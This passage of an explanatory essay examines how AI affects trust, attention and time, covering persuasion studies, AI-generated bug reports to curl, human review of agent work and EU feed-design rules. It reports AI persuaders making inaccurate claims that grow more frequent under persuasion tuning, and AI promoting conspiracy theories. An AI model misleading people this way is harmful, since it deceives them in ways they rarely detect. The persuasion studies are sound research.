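*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults in three experiments. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after talking to a model instructed to argue for one side. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

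When told only to be as persuasive as possible, the models moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a control group. Telling them to use facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point. In the first experiment, about two-fifths of the effect remained a month later.

Across all conditions, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but when the researchers told a 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training would move opinion by 15.9 points, with about 30% of claims inaccurate.

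One of these experiments closely resembles the situation described by the theory of omitted values, because it chose replies using a score that did not include accuracy. The researchers trained a model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, open models wrote at least twelve replies, and the software sent the one with the highest prediction. This made the models 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims slightly, by 2.2 percentage points. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive, which suggests that false claims were a by-product of making many claims quickly. A developer who also rewarded accuracy might therefore lose little persuasive power.

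### Debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from June 2026 that has since been revised, compared AI with skilled debaters. Participants discussed a British policy by text with either a person or an AI and were not told which. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000.

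| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Coached debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but this did not significantly improve their results. The AI normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it lost its lead and only tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

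The researchers also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

The most important result for trust may be that participants could hardly tell when they were hearing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. A conversation typically lasted 14 minutes, but checking all 37 of its claims at three minutes each would take nearly two hours.

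The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations. The participants were strangers to their persuaders and had signed up for paid surveys. A friend who knows them well, or a canvasser who meets them in person, might do better against the AI.

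### Whether people would choose to listen

Outside a study, a chatbot can persuade only people who choose to talk to it. For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to a political chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw it, fewer than 1% made at least two statements in a conversation with the chatbot.

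Chen and colleagues' cost estimate is weak evidence that chatbots persuade voters more cheaply than video advertisements do. They estimated a cost of $48 to $74 per persuaded voter for chatbots and $100 for videos, but they assumed that outside experiments chatbots would keep their full effect and videos would keep only 1% of theirs. The median expert they consulted expected videos to keep 14%, which would reduce the cost of videos to about $7 per persuaded voter.

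Getting people to talk to a chatbot is a serious problem for a political campaign, but hardly one for a company whose chatbot they already use. The company could influence users during conversations they started for other reasons, and they might return often enough to offset the fading of that influence over time.

### Applications that no longer prove effort

AI can also weaken trust without persuading anyone, by making signs of effort easy to imitate. Suppose half of all applicants for a job are able, and that 80% of the able ones and 20% of the others write a letter tailored to it. An employer who reads such a letter can be 80% confident that its writer is able. If a program then writes these letters for everyone, the employer's confidence falls to 50%, the same as before reading it. Economists call the original letter a costly signal, which is informative because sending it is harder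 for people who lack the quality it indicates.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied job proposals on Freelancer.com, where clients hire people for short jobs such as coding. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal responded to the client's post. Before chatbots spread, scoring one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as asking for $26 less. After March 2024, it helped only as much as asking for about $15 less. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, higher-scoring ones tended to have taken less time to write.

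Clients looked at about 17 proposals per job instead of 12, but these were a smaller share of the proposals they received, so honest applicants found it harder to get noticed.

In a simulation where proposals carry no information, Galdin and Silbert found that clients hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The actual effects in the months after the site introduced the tool look milder. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that the correlation between tailored letters and replies from clients fell by 52%, while the correlation between replies and workers' reputation scores rose by 22%. They found no change in overall hiring, wages or completed jobs. Clients apparently switched to relying on reputation, which is harder to fake. That may protect them well enough, but newcomers have no work history to show.

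### The liar's dividend

Easy imitation also helps people who want to deny something real. Suppose a genuine recording shows a mayor taking a bribe, and he says it is fake. Voters will probably not believe him if they think one such recording in a hundred is fake, but some will if they think it is one in three, although nobody has faked anything. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this advantage the liar's dividend. According to a Brennan Center essay, they reason that false denials become more believable as the public learns how realistic fakes can be.

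Williamson's *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability* reports experiments in which politicians facing a scandal kept more support by falsely calling the story fake news than by apologizing or saying nothing. The tactic worked on voters of different parties, but less well when there was video of the wrongdoing. That difference may shrink as convincing fake video becomes cheaper to make.

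PoliSciData, summarizing the same research, reports no measurable fall in general trust in the media after false denials. If that trust were like a shared pasture, each false denial should reduce it. A single denial in a survey may be too little to change such an attitude. Liars may also mostly exploit doubts people already have, and so do less damage to everyone else than the comparison implies.

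### Conversations that correct false beliefs

The persuasive power that worries critics can also make people's beliefs more accurate. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded with evidence about their particular theory. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The Science Media Centre reports that fact-checkers found 99% of a sample of the AI's arguments to be true.

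The same method can also promote conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that people are not inherently harder for an AI to mislead than to inform. However, corrections reversed the effect, and instructing the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies. Whether AI persuasion leaves people better informed therefore depends mainly on the instructions and safeguards that developers and their customers choose, which users usually can't see.

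### Labels and signatures

One response is to tell people more about what they are reading. Since 2 August 2026, European Union law has required chatbot providers to tell users that they are dealing with an AI. Just before the rule took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested labels on 1,500 British adults who talked to a persuasive chatbot (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026).

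| What participants saw | Change in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| A label saying that AI generated the content | 13.1 |
| The same label and the chatbot's persuasive instructions | 6.3 |

The plain label made no difference, probably because at least 98% of participants in every group realized they were talking to an AI. They learned something new from the instructions, including that the chatbot was supposed to hide its purpose. A vaguer warning may achieve less. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports that in a shopping experiment, 55.5% of participants still chose a sponsored product after being warned that the chatbot would promote some items and seeing those items labeled "Sponsored". This was 5.7 points fewer than without the warning and label, a difference that could be due to chance. Disclosing instructions also depends on the honesty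 of whoever writes the disclosure, so it would need outside checks.

Provenance tools instead attach a digital signature to a photo or document, so that software can confirm who signed it and whether anyone has changed it since. If this cut the time needed to check a message from three minutes to fifteen seconds, the woman could check all 40 in ten minutes. But a message with a valid signature can still contain false claims, and people who don't use the tools may come under suspicion.

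### When less trust is better

A decline in trust can be an improvement if it brings people's trust closer to what each source deserves. Someone who used to believe every email that appeared to come from her bank is better off if she now checks some of them, and people may be right to become warier of chatbots trained to flatter them.

This makes surveys of trust hard to interpret. Suppose half of the messages people receive are true, and two groups both start by trusting 90% of messages, whether true or false. After a year, the first group trusts 60% of the true messages and 20% of the false ones, while the second trusts 60% of each. Average trust has fallen to 40% in the first group and 60% in the second. A survey would record a bigger loss of trust in the first group, although only that group has learned to tell true messages from false ones.

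Americans' trust in the news media had been falling in polls for decades before chatbots became common, so a further fall would be weak evidence that AI was the cause. Polls also record only what people say, and someone who says she distrusts AI may still act on its answers without checking them.

### Where trust fits in the argument

Trust therefore belongs with premise (3) rather than with hours and attention in premise (1), because when people can no longer rely on familiar signs of honesty or effort, checking takes time they would rather spend on something else. If they don't check, they save the time but base more decisions on false information. Either way, much of the loss falls on people other than the sender. People face the same choice between checking and trusting when an AI agent hands over finished work.

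The claim is strongest for messages from strangers, who have little reputation to lose and whose messages are slow to check. It is much weaker when people know each other or can check a message easily and reliably. The size of the effect is unknown because none of these studies measured how much more time people now spend checking what they read.

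## Agents that finish tasks and the people who must check them

An invoice agent can use up people's attention even though nobody designs it to keep them looking at a screen. Someone has to read each question it asks, each notification it sends and each piece of work it submits.

Suppose developers train the woman's work agent using a score that measures only the share of invoices it pays correctly. On one doubtful invoice, it would be right 98% of the time if it decided alone and 99% if it asked her. If a wrong payment costs her firm $50, asking saves 50 cents on average but takes four minutes of her time, worth $1.33 at $20 an hour. If the agent would be right only 95% of the time alone, asking would save $2 on average and be worth her time. Training favours asking in both cases because the score doesn't count her time.

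The agent therefore fits the weaker version of premise (2). It uses up *review capacity*, the amount of checking, answering and approving that people can do well in a given period. A reviewer could click "approve" several hundred times an hour, but she would not be checking what she approved.

### Simon's test, counted in minutes

An agent that finishes tasks saves attention, by the test in Simon's lecture, only if "it listens and thinks more than it speaks" (reprinted by Conversable Economist). Simon thought a management information system should cut the time a manager spends receiving information, not bring her everything she might need.

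Suppose 100 invoices arrive each day, and the woman used to spend three minutes on each, or 300 minutes in all. The agent settles 89 and forwards 11, which take her four minutes each, or 44 minutes. It passes the test easily. If it also sends a notice about every invoice it has settled, and each notice takes half a minute to read, her total rises to about 89 minutes. Then someone switches on a feature that writes reports on 25 suppliers, one for each, that each take ten minutes to read. Nobody used to read such reports, so they replace no earlier work, and her total rises to 339 minutes.

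Agents that write are more likely than agents that sort to add work for the people who check them. A coding agent can turn a one-sentence request into 400 lines of code. That may save the programmer a day of typing, but a colleague still has to read the code. An agent can therefore save time overall and still increase the demand on the people who check its work.

### A queue of questions

The delay before a person answers can rise very steeply as she approaches her limit. Suppose each question takes the woman four minutes on average, so she can answer 15 an hour. If λ questions arrive per hour at random times, and the answers also vary randomly in length, the average time from question to answer is

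T = 1/(15 − λ) hours

| Questions an hour | Share of her time spent answering | Average time to an answer | Average number of open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40% | 7 minutes | 0.7 |
| 12 | 80% | 20 minutes | 4 |
| 14 | 93% | 1 hour | 14 |
| 14.5 | 97% | 2 hours | 29 |
| 15 or more | 100% | No stable value | Keeps growing |

If each agent asks two questions an hour, a supervisor who can answer about 15 an hour can oversee six agents with an average delay of 20 minutes. Adding a seventh agent raises the average delay to an hour. With an eighth, the backlog of unanswered questions grows by about one an hour for as long as she works.

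The delays arise because questions come in bunches, and she can't save the idle minutes between bunches for later. If every answer took exactly four minutes, the average delay at 14 questions an hour would fall from an hour to 32 minutes, but she still couldn't answer more than 15 an hour.

She can also shorten the queue by checking less carefully. If she spends three minutes on each question instead of four, she can answer 20 an hour, and eight agents cause an average delay of only 15 minutes. A manager who measured only the delay would think she had solved the problem.

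### Several agents and one person

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models how several agents should share one person. Each agent has one task and lacks one piece of information, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for a purchase. In each period it can search old records for the information or continue with parts of the task that don't depend on it. It can also submit a question to the person, who is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. While the question waits, the agent can keep working or searching, and it can withdraw the question if it finds the answer. The aim is to minimize the total cost of delay, searches, interruptions and answers.

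Each failed search makes the next one less promising. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the records contain the date, and a search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search then has a 30% chance of success, the second 21% if the first fails, and the third 14% if both fail, so at some point the agent should stop searching and ask. Wang and colleagues also show that an agent with other work to do can be right to ask sooner than an idle one, because it can do that work while it waits for the answer, whereas searching would delay it. An agent that asks few questions is therefore not necessarily well designed.

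It would be convenient if each agent could work out a priority for its own question and the person simply answered the highest one. Wang and colleagues prove that no such ranking is optimal in every case. In their example the person is always available, and the tasks are:

| Task | Cost of each period's delay | Chance that a search finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

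If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first, for an expected total cost of 6.10 instead of 6.14. If C is also waiting, she should answer B first, for 7.36 instead of 7.65. While she answers B, A's agent searches and probably succeeds, which leaves her free for C. If she answered A first, B and C would probably both still need her. A and B are the same in both cases, so a score computed from each task alone cannot order them correctly in both.

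The policy that Wang and colleagues propose instead uses a *pairwise price of shared attention*. This is the extra expected cost of two tasks when they share one person:

price = cost when they share her − cost of the first with its own person − cost of the second with its own person

In the simplest case, both agents can only wait for her. The price is then the smaller delay cost multiplied by the average time until she is available. If the delay costs are 4 and 1 and she is available half the time, the less urgent task waits two extra periods, so the price is 2. The policy adds up the prices for all pairs of tasks and takes them into account in each decision, so an agent searches more when other agents need her.

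In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, this policy cost on average 18% less than always asking about the most urgent task first, 31% less than asking in random order, and 29% less than searching once before every question. Most of these savings came from each agent deciding sensibly whether to search or ask. A policy that did this but ignored the other agents came within 1.2% of the lowest possible cost on average. Coordination mattered more as the number of agents grew, and with 48 tasks the pairwise policy cost 12% less than the policy that ignored other agents.

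The model leaves out much of what makes checking hard. In it, the person never tires or gives a wrong answer. A smaller test, in which language models carried out purchasing tasks, used a script in place of the person.

### Review at a company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague usually reads before the author merges it.

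| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Median lines per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company reached its target after ten months. Its total number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so the load on each reviewer doubled. People approved about half of all pull requests without comment, both before and after.

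If the pull requests in the first column numbered 1,000, about 390 of them had a human comment and 110 had no human review. With 3.1 times as many pull requests, about 650 had a human comment and 990 had no human review, so the number without human review rose about ninefold. Commented reviews increased only about as much as the number of reviewers, and the median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month. People may already have been doing as much careful review as they could, or they may have had less to add once an AI reviewer had commented.

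The effect on quality is unclear. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, did not rise as a share of pull requests. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but reverts would not reveal faults nobody has noticed yet or code that is becoming harder to maintain. The company's target was also a proxy. It counted merged pull requests, not how well anyone understood them, so losing human review did not affect it. Some of the extra work also moved into people's own time, as the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%.

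These findings come from one company with generous AI budgets, whose developers chose when to start using the tools. Open-source projects show a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code published by 224 organizations that work on AI. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. Among people who run fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%, though it was only about 50% for the same kind of contributor in early 2024, before such agents were in use.

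### The volunteers who maintain curl

Volunteer projects often can't assign more people to review, as managers at a company can. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free program for transferring data that has perhaps 30 billion installations. From 2019 the project paid a bounty to people who found security flaws in curl. According to Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, more than 15% of reports used to describe real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the share fell below 5% as people submitted reports that AI had invented or embellished. Each report occupied three or four members of the seven-person security team for between half an hour and three hours each, and some members had perhaps three hours a week for curl.

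Stenberg tried several ways to hold back the false reports, according to LWN's account of his 2026 talk. He added a form that asked whether the reporter had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. People he banned could open a new account the next day. According to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*, seven reports arrived within 16 hours in January 2026. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of that month.

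False reports then became rare, but the team's workload grew. *Nödrop*, a Swedish news article in Elektroniktidningen, gives an average of one report every 50 hours in 2025 and one a day by the spring of 2026. About 15% of them again described real vulnerabilities, and another 30% described lesser bugs. If each report takes three and a half person-hours to check, the team spent about 70 hours per real vulnerability when one report in twenty was genuine, and about 23 hours at the new rate. But the weekly total rose from 12 hours to 25, and probably further, because better reports take longer to assess, according to Stenberg's slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026).

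Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that the backlog grew unless the team handled reports about as fast as they arrived. He was spending nearly all his working days on them, and his wife had told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours. This is one man's account, but it describes the kind of loss that premise (3) is about.

The reports continued in the autumn, at about ten a day for several days, according to Stenberg's weekly report of 24 October 2026. At that rate, the same arithmetic gives 35 hours a week for each of the seven team members. On 5 November, a single automated email from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service the project had asked to join, listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 other bugs. The scanner rated 44 of the 45 low in severity, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026). Stenberg thought other people with similar tools would probably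 have found the flaws and reported them separately.

People often tell Stenberg to ignore whatever AI produces. In *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026), he replies that most of the reports are now accurate, and that ignoring a real flaw leaves users exposed. His case suggests that better AI may not solve the problem. The team could stop rewarding the reports when most were false, but it has to deal with them now that most are accurate.

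The work also does some good, since each confirmed flaw leads to a safer program. But the benefit per report may be shrinking. As of May 2026, nobody had found a high-severity flaw in curl since 2023. Stenberg complains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that AI tools increasingly find problems in strange combinations of options that hardly anyone would use.

Elektroniktidningen lists 28 projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, that have told Stenberg they see the same trend as curl. Another of its articles, *New problem*, reports that several people can find and submit the same flaw within days, so maintainers may have to read about it more than once.

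Scientific publishing relies on similar unpaid work. If a paper needs three reviews of four hours each, it takes up twelve hours of other researchers' time however quickly its authors wrote it. In October 2025 the main preprint server for computer science stopped accepting survey articles and opinion papers that had not already passed peer review, because language models had made them easy to produce. AI accounts for only part of the growth in the field's submissions, which were already rising quickly before chatbots arrived.

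### Approving without reading

When requests arrive faster than people can check them, approval may be handed to software, as eventually happened with some pull requests at the company that He and colleagues studied. People can also approve requests without giving them much thought. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests written by people with AI help were closed without an explicit review. AI-assisted pull requests from people with little or no ownership of the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, the reverse of the pattern for work done without AI.

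A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it closely and found nothing wrong. It can even be sensible to approve a request unread. Suppose an agent's payment requests are right 199 times out of 200, and a wrong one costs $200. Checking a request saves $1 on average but uses $1.33 of the reviewer's time, so she does better to approve it unread. But the firm's records then show that a person approved every payment, although nobody considered any of them. The firm might do better to let the agent make small payments without approval and have the reviewer examine ten of them at random each week. She would spend less time and give real thought to each payment she examined.

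People who get frequent requests can also learn to ignore the ones that matter. *When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) models a person who heeds an AI's advice with some probability, which falls by 30% each time she gets advice she didn't need. Five unneeded pieces of advice in a row reduce it from 100% to 17%. In the simulation, she made 77% of decisions correctly with no advice, 85% with constant advice and 91% when the AI advised her only where she was likely to need it. The model assumes the advice is always right, and Steyvers and Mayer have not yet tested their assumptions on real people. If the model is roughly correct, an agent that asks about everything gets less careful answers to its important questions.

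Answering an agent's requests for approval leaves a person less time to deliberate. If she answers 12 requests an hour and each takes four minutes, she has 12 minutes left, in scattered pieces. She may never get the uninterrupted half hour in which she would have asked whether the firm should be using a particular supplier at all.

### Letting AI do the checking

If AI can do the work, it may also be able to review it. Suppose five of 100 changes contain a serious fault, and an AI reviewer flags four of these along with six sound changes. The reviewer passes Simon's test because it takes in 100 changes and flags only ten. A person can then read those ten carefully instead of skimming all 100. If she catches all four faults, only one gets through, whereas skimming might have missed two or three.

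AI review works less well if the reviewer tends to miss the same faults the AI writer makes, which is plausible when both come from similar models. AI reviewers can also lack context. The curl project uses them, but Stenberg describes AI in his slides as great at finding bugs and still weak at understanding which ones matter for security.

When Stenberg ended curl's bounty, he noted that pull requests were not a problem, because about 200 automated tests had to pass before anyone spent time on one. By October 2026 they had become a problem, as more and more contributors sent changes made with AI, along with long generated explanations. He suspected that some of them did not understand their own submissions. The tests can show that a change works, but a maintainer still has to decide whether the project should have it. Curl now lets each contributor have only two pull requests open at a time,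 which moves some of the waiting from the maintainers to the contributors.

### Asking fewer questions

Agents can also search for an answer before they ask a person. Wang and colleagues tested this with real language models. When searches had a high cost and the person was rarely available, the policy that ignored other agents never searched and asked all four questions in each set of tasks. The pairwise policy made 3.6 searches on average and asked three questions. Its total cost was 11% lower, but this figure is uncertain because the test covered only ten sets of tasks in that setting. When the person was always available, searching once before each question had the highest cost of any rule, because she could have answered at once.

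Agents that ask fewer questions can also make worse mistakes. Agents in the model never guess, but real ones do, and they will guess more if developers penalize questions too heavily. In the invoice example, the agent would pay correctly 95% of the time alone and 99% of the time with the woman's help. If developers charge it $5 for each question, it will guess, even though asking would save the firm $2 on average and use only $1.33 of her time. Guessing may not even save her attention. If she needs two hours to correct a wrong payment, answering the question takes her four minutes but saves her nearly five on average.

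A better charge would equal the value of her time plus the loss from delaying other questions in the queue. That loss depends on how many agents are waiting, which an individual agent can't see, so whoever runs the agents would have to set that part of the charge centrally.

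## Whether AI can return time and attention to people

If AI did enough of the woman's chores and paid work to free several hours a day, she could have more time for sleep, friends and thought than she has now, even if her video app still took more of her evening than she would like. This reply is hard to dismiss because it accepts that hours are fixed and that feeds compete for them.

In the earlier time budget, she spent four of her sixteen uncommitted hours on a feed, which left twelve for sleep, company and thought instead of the fifteen that would have suited her best. If AI frees two hours and the feed still takes a quarter of her uncommitted time, she spends 4.5 hours on the feed and has 13.5 for the rest. If AI frees four hours, she spends five on the feed and has the full fifteen for the rest. The reply therefore fails only if the feed, or something else, takes nearly all the time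 that AI saves.

### What household appliances did

Advertisers once made a similar promise about washing machines and vacuum cleaners. In 1974 the sociologist Joann Vanek reported that American housewives without paid jobs had spent about as long on housework in the 1960s as in the 1920s, although many had acquired such appliances. In *More Work for Mother* (1983), the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued that machines made each task easier, but families came to expect cleaner clothes and homes. Housewives also took over work that laundresses, servants, husbands and children used to do.

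Suppose a load of washing takes four hours by hand and one by machine. If the family goes from one load a week to four, the housewife saves no time, but the family benefits from cleaner clothes.

Over a longer period, however, women's housework fell. *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States* (Ramey, 2009) estimated that it dropped by about six hours a week between 1900 and 1965 and by another twelve by 2005, while men's rose by 13 hours over the century. According to NBER's *Hours Spent in Homemaking Have Changed Little This Century* (2008), these figures cover people aged 18 to 64 and include cooking, shopping and looking after relatives as well as cleaning. If there were equal numbers of men and women, the average adult of that age did only about two and a half hours less a week in 2005 than in 1900. Across the whole population, including children and older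 people, Ramey found a slight increase.

Ramey's results are compatible with Vanek's because Vanek's finding of unchanged hours applied only to women without paid jobs, while Ramey's average also reflects women who took paid jobs. Two-thirds of the fall in women's housework came after 1965, when many homes had already owned the main appliances for years. Appliances alone apparently weren't enough to cut the hours. Women also needed a reason to stop raising the standard of housework, and a job provided one. But much of the time they saved went to paid work, which gave them wages and more independence. The economists Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst found that leisure also rose between 1965 and 2003, mainly because men did less paid work and women did less housework.

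### Time saved, hours worked and leisure

Much the same can happen with AI in an office. Suppose the invoice agent cuts the woman's daily checking from 300 minutes to 44. Her manager fills most of the time saved with other work, and she goes home half an hour earlier. She spends half of that time talking to her brother and half watching clips she would rather have skipped.

| | Minutes a day |
|---|---|
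| Time saved on invoices | 256 |
| Reduction in working hours | 30 |
| Increase in endorsed leisure | 15 |

Researchers can accurately measure how much time AI saves on tasks and still learn almost nothing about whether people approve of how they spent the time they gained. Most studies of AI at work measure time saved, fewer record working hours, and hardly any cover people's views of how they used the saved time.

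In 2025 the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers to official employment records. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time, or roughly an hour of a 37-hour week, but their recorded hours and earnings hardly changed. The saved time stayed within the working week, perhaps spent on other tasks or longer breaks.

The time workers save with AI doesn't seem to lead reliably to more output. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) surveyed workers about how AI had changed their output and the time they spent on particular tasks. The time savings were substantial, but their correlation with changes in output was practically zero (0.008), and it remained indistinguishable from zero after controlling for occupation, industry and personal characteristics. Workers may have used the time to improve quality, to do tasks the survey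 didn't match to the savings, or to rest. They may also have misjudged the changes, and random errors in both answers would hide a real connection. The researchers expect output to rise as people gain experience with the tools, which would leave less of the saved time for rest.

*AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) offers the least encouraging evidence for the reply. It used American time diaries from 2004 to 2023 and found that people in occupations more exposed to AI worked longer days and had less leisure, particularly after the release of ChatGPT. The leisure they lost was mainly socializing rather than screen time, and socializing is one of the activities that premise (3) is about.

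Jiang and colleagues give three reasons why a tool that saves time might lengthen the workday. If AI lets a worker do more in an hour, an extra hour of her work becomes worth more to her firm, which may offer her more to work it. AI can also make it easier for managers to monitor employees and reward longer effort. Finally, workers with worse alternatives may accept less attractive terms. The association between AI and longer working hours was stronger where workers had little bargaining power.

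These are associations between occupations and hours, not experimental results. Exposed occupations also changed in other ways. For instance, more of their members began working from home. The diaries end about a year after ChatGPT appeared, long before agents could finish whole tasks, so they can't show what happens when AI replaces work instead of making it more productive.

Expanding work can have benefits. If every firm in an industry processes more invoices at the same cost, competition may lower prices, and the woman pays less when she shops. But Becker and Linder's analysis implies that cheaper goods don't give her more free time in the evening.

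### Software that guards attention

AI could also help by reducing the number of things that reach people. The simplest way to do this, delivering notifications in batches, needs no AI. In 2019 Nicholas Fitz, Kostadin Kushlev and colleagues published a two-week trial with 237 smartphone users. People whose notifications arrived in three batches a day felt more attentive, in a better mood and more in control of their phones than people who received them as usual. Those who received no notifications gained little and became more anxious about missing something. These results were self-reported, and they don't show that batching gave people more free time. Fewer notifications may not save time, since sending people fewer but more relevant ones eventually increased the time they spent on Facebook.

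Batching could delay a message from her brother at the station for hours. An assistant that understands messages could let the urgent ones through. Suppose she gets 60 notifications a day, of which three are urgent, and the assistant lets through 95% of the urgent ones and 5% of the rest. She sees about six a day and misses an urgent one about once a week. If each interruption takes a minute, she saves 54 minutes a day. But if missing one urgent message makes her distrust the assistant, and she starts skimming the 54 messages it holds back at half a minute each, she loses half of that saving.

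Somebody has to pay for such an assistant. If it costs $20 a month and saves ten minutes a day, its user gets back about five hours a month at $4 an hour, which many people would consider cheap. A free assistant needs another source of income. If an assistant earns a commission on purchases, as Meta plans for Muse, its maker has a reason to let shops' offers through. An employer may also pay for an assistant, but probably so that employees can deal with more messages rather than leave earlier. People who can't afford a subscription could therefore end up with assistants that partly serve somebody else's interests.

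A platform can also refuse to cooperate with outside software. The extension in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge could reorder feeds only on desktop computers. Much scrolling happens in phone apps, and the owners of those apps decide what other programs can change in them.

Limits that people set for themselves need less cooperation, but they work only if they are inconvenient to break. The limit tool in the "Digital Addiction" experiment reduced use, and most users could not override it immediately. TikTok's one-hour daily limit for users aged 13 to 17 is weaker. Nairametrics' *EU rules TikTok's addictive design breaches law, risks 6% global turnover fine* (2026) reports that the European Commission considers the warnings ineffective because users can easily dismiss them. The Commission also criticized TikTok's parental controls because they take parents time and technical effort to set up.

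### Ranking by what people say they want

Changing what a feed ranks for is a more direct remedy. Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026) reports that on 6 November 2026 the Commission suggested that TikTok stop using viewing time to choose videos and rely more on users' explicit preferences. The Commission found that a user who presses "not interested" may keep getting similar videos because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to that request, according to ČT24's *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK*.

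The two suggestions work better together. In the earlier ranking example, a clip of strangers quarrelling scored 2.05 and her brother's clip 1.60. If the engineers remove only the term for watching to the end, the scores fall to 1.45 and 1.10. The quarrel still comes first because of the replies it attracts, which shows that other signals can produce the same ranking when a rule bans only one. If the engineers also add the chance that she would say she wants more clips like this one, with a weight of one, her brother's clip leads by 1.80 to 1.65.

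The alternative rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge hardly changed how long people used the platforms, so ranking by what people want is more likely to improve the time they spend on a feed than to reduce it.

### European rules on design

The Commission has made three such findings about feeds and their design in 2026, all under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create.

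| Date | Subject | Changes the Commission suggested |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok's addictive design | Disable infinite scroll over time, add effective breaks, including at night, and adapt the recommender |
| 10 July | Facebook and Instagram | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks and rank less by engagement |
| 6 November | TikTok's For You feed | Rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time and make controls easier to use |

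Computer Weekly's *European Commission* describes the February finding, and Erkul Dayanç's *EU says Meta's 'addictive' Facebook, Instagram design may breach Digital Services Act* (2026) describes the one in July. All three are preliminary. The companies can inspect the evidence and reply before the Commission makes a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". NDTV Profit's *EU Escalates TikTok Probe Over Algorithmic Rabbit Holes* reports that TikTok said in November it already gives users "direct and intuitive control". Deutschlandfunk's *Suchtgefahr* (2026) reports that TikTok also offers a feed without personalized content, as EU law requires.

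On 11 November the Commission proposed a broader law, the Digital Fairness Act, which would apply to businesses of all sizes that sell to or serve consumers and would replace the EU's existing rules on unfair commercial practices. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) explains that one clause treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". Consumer law could therefore cover time that a manipulative design takes from people, even if they buy nothing.

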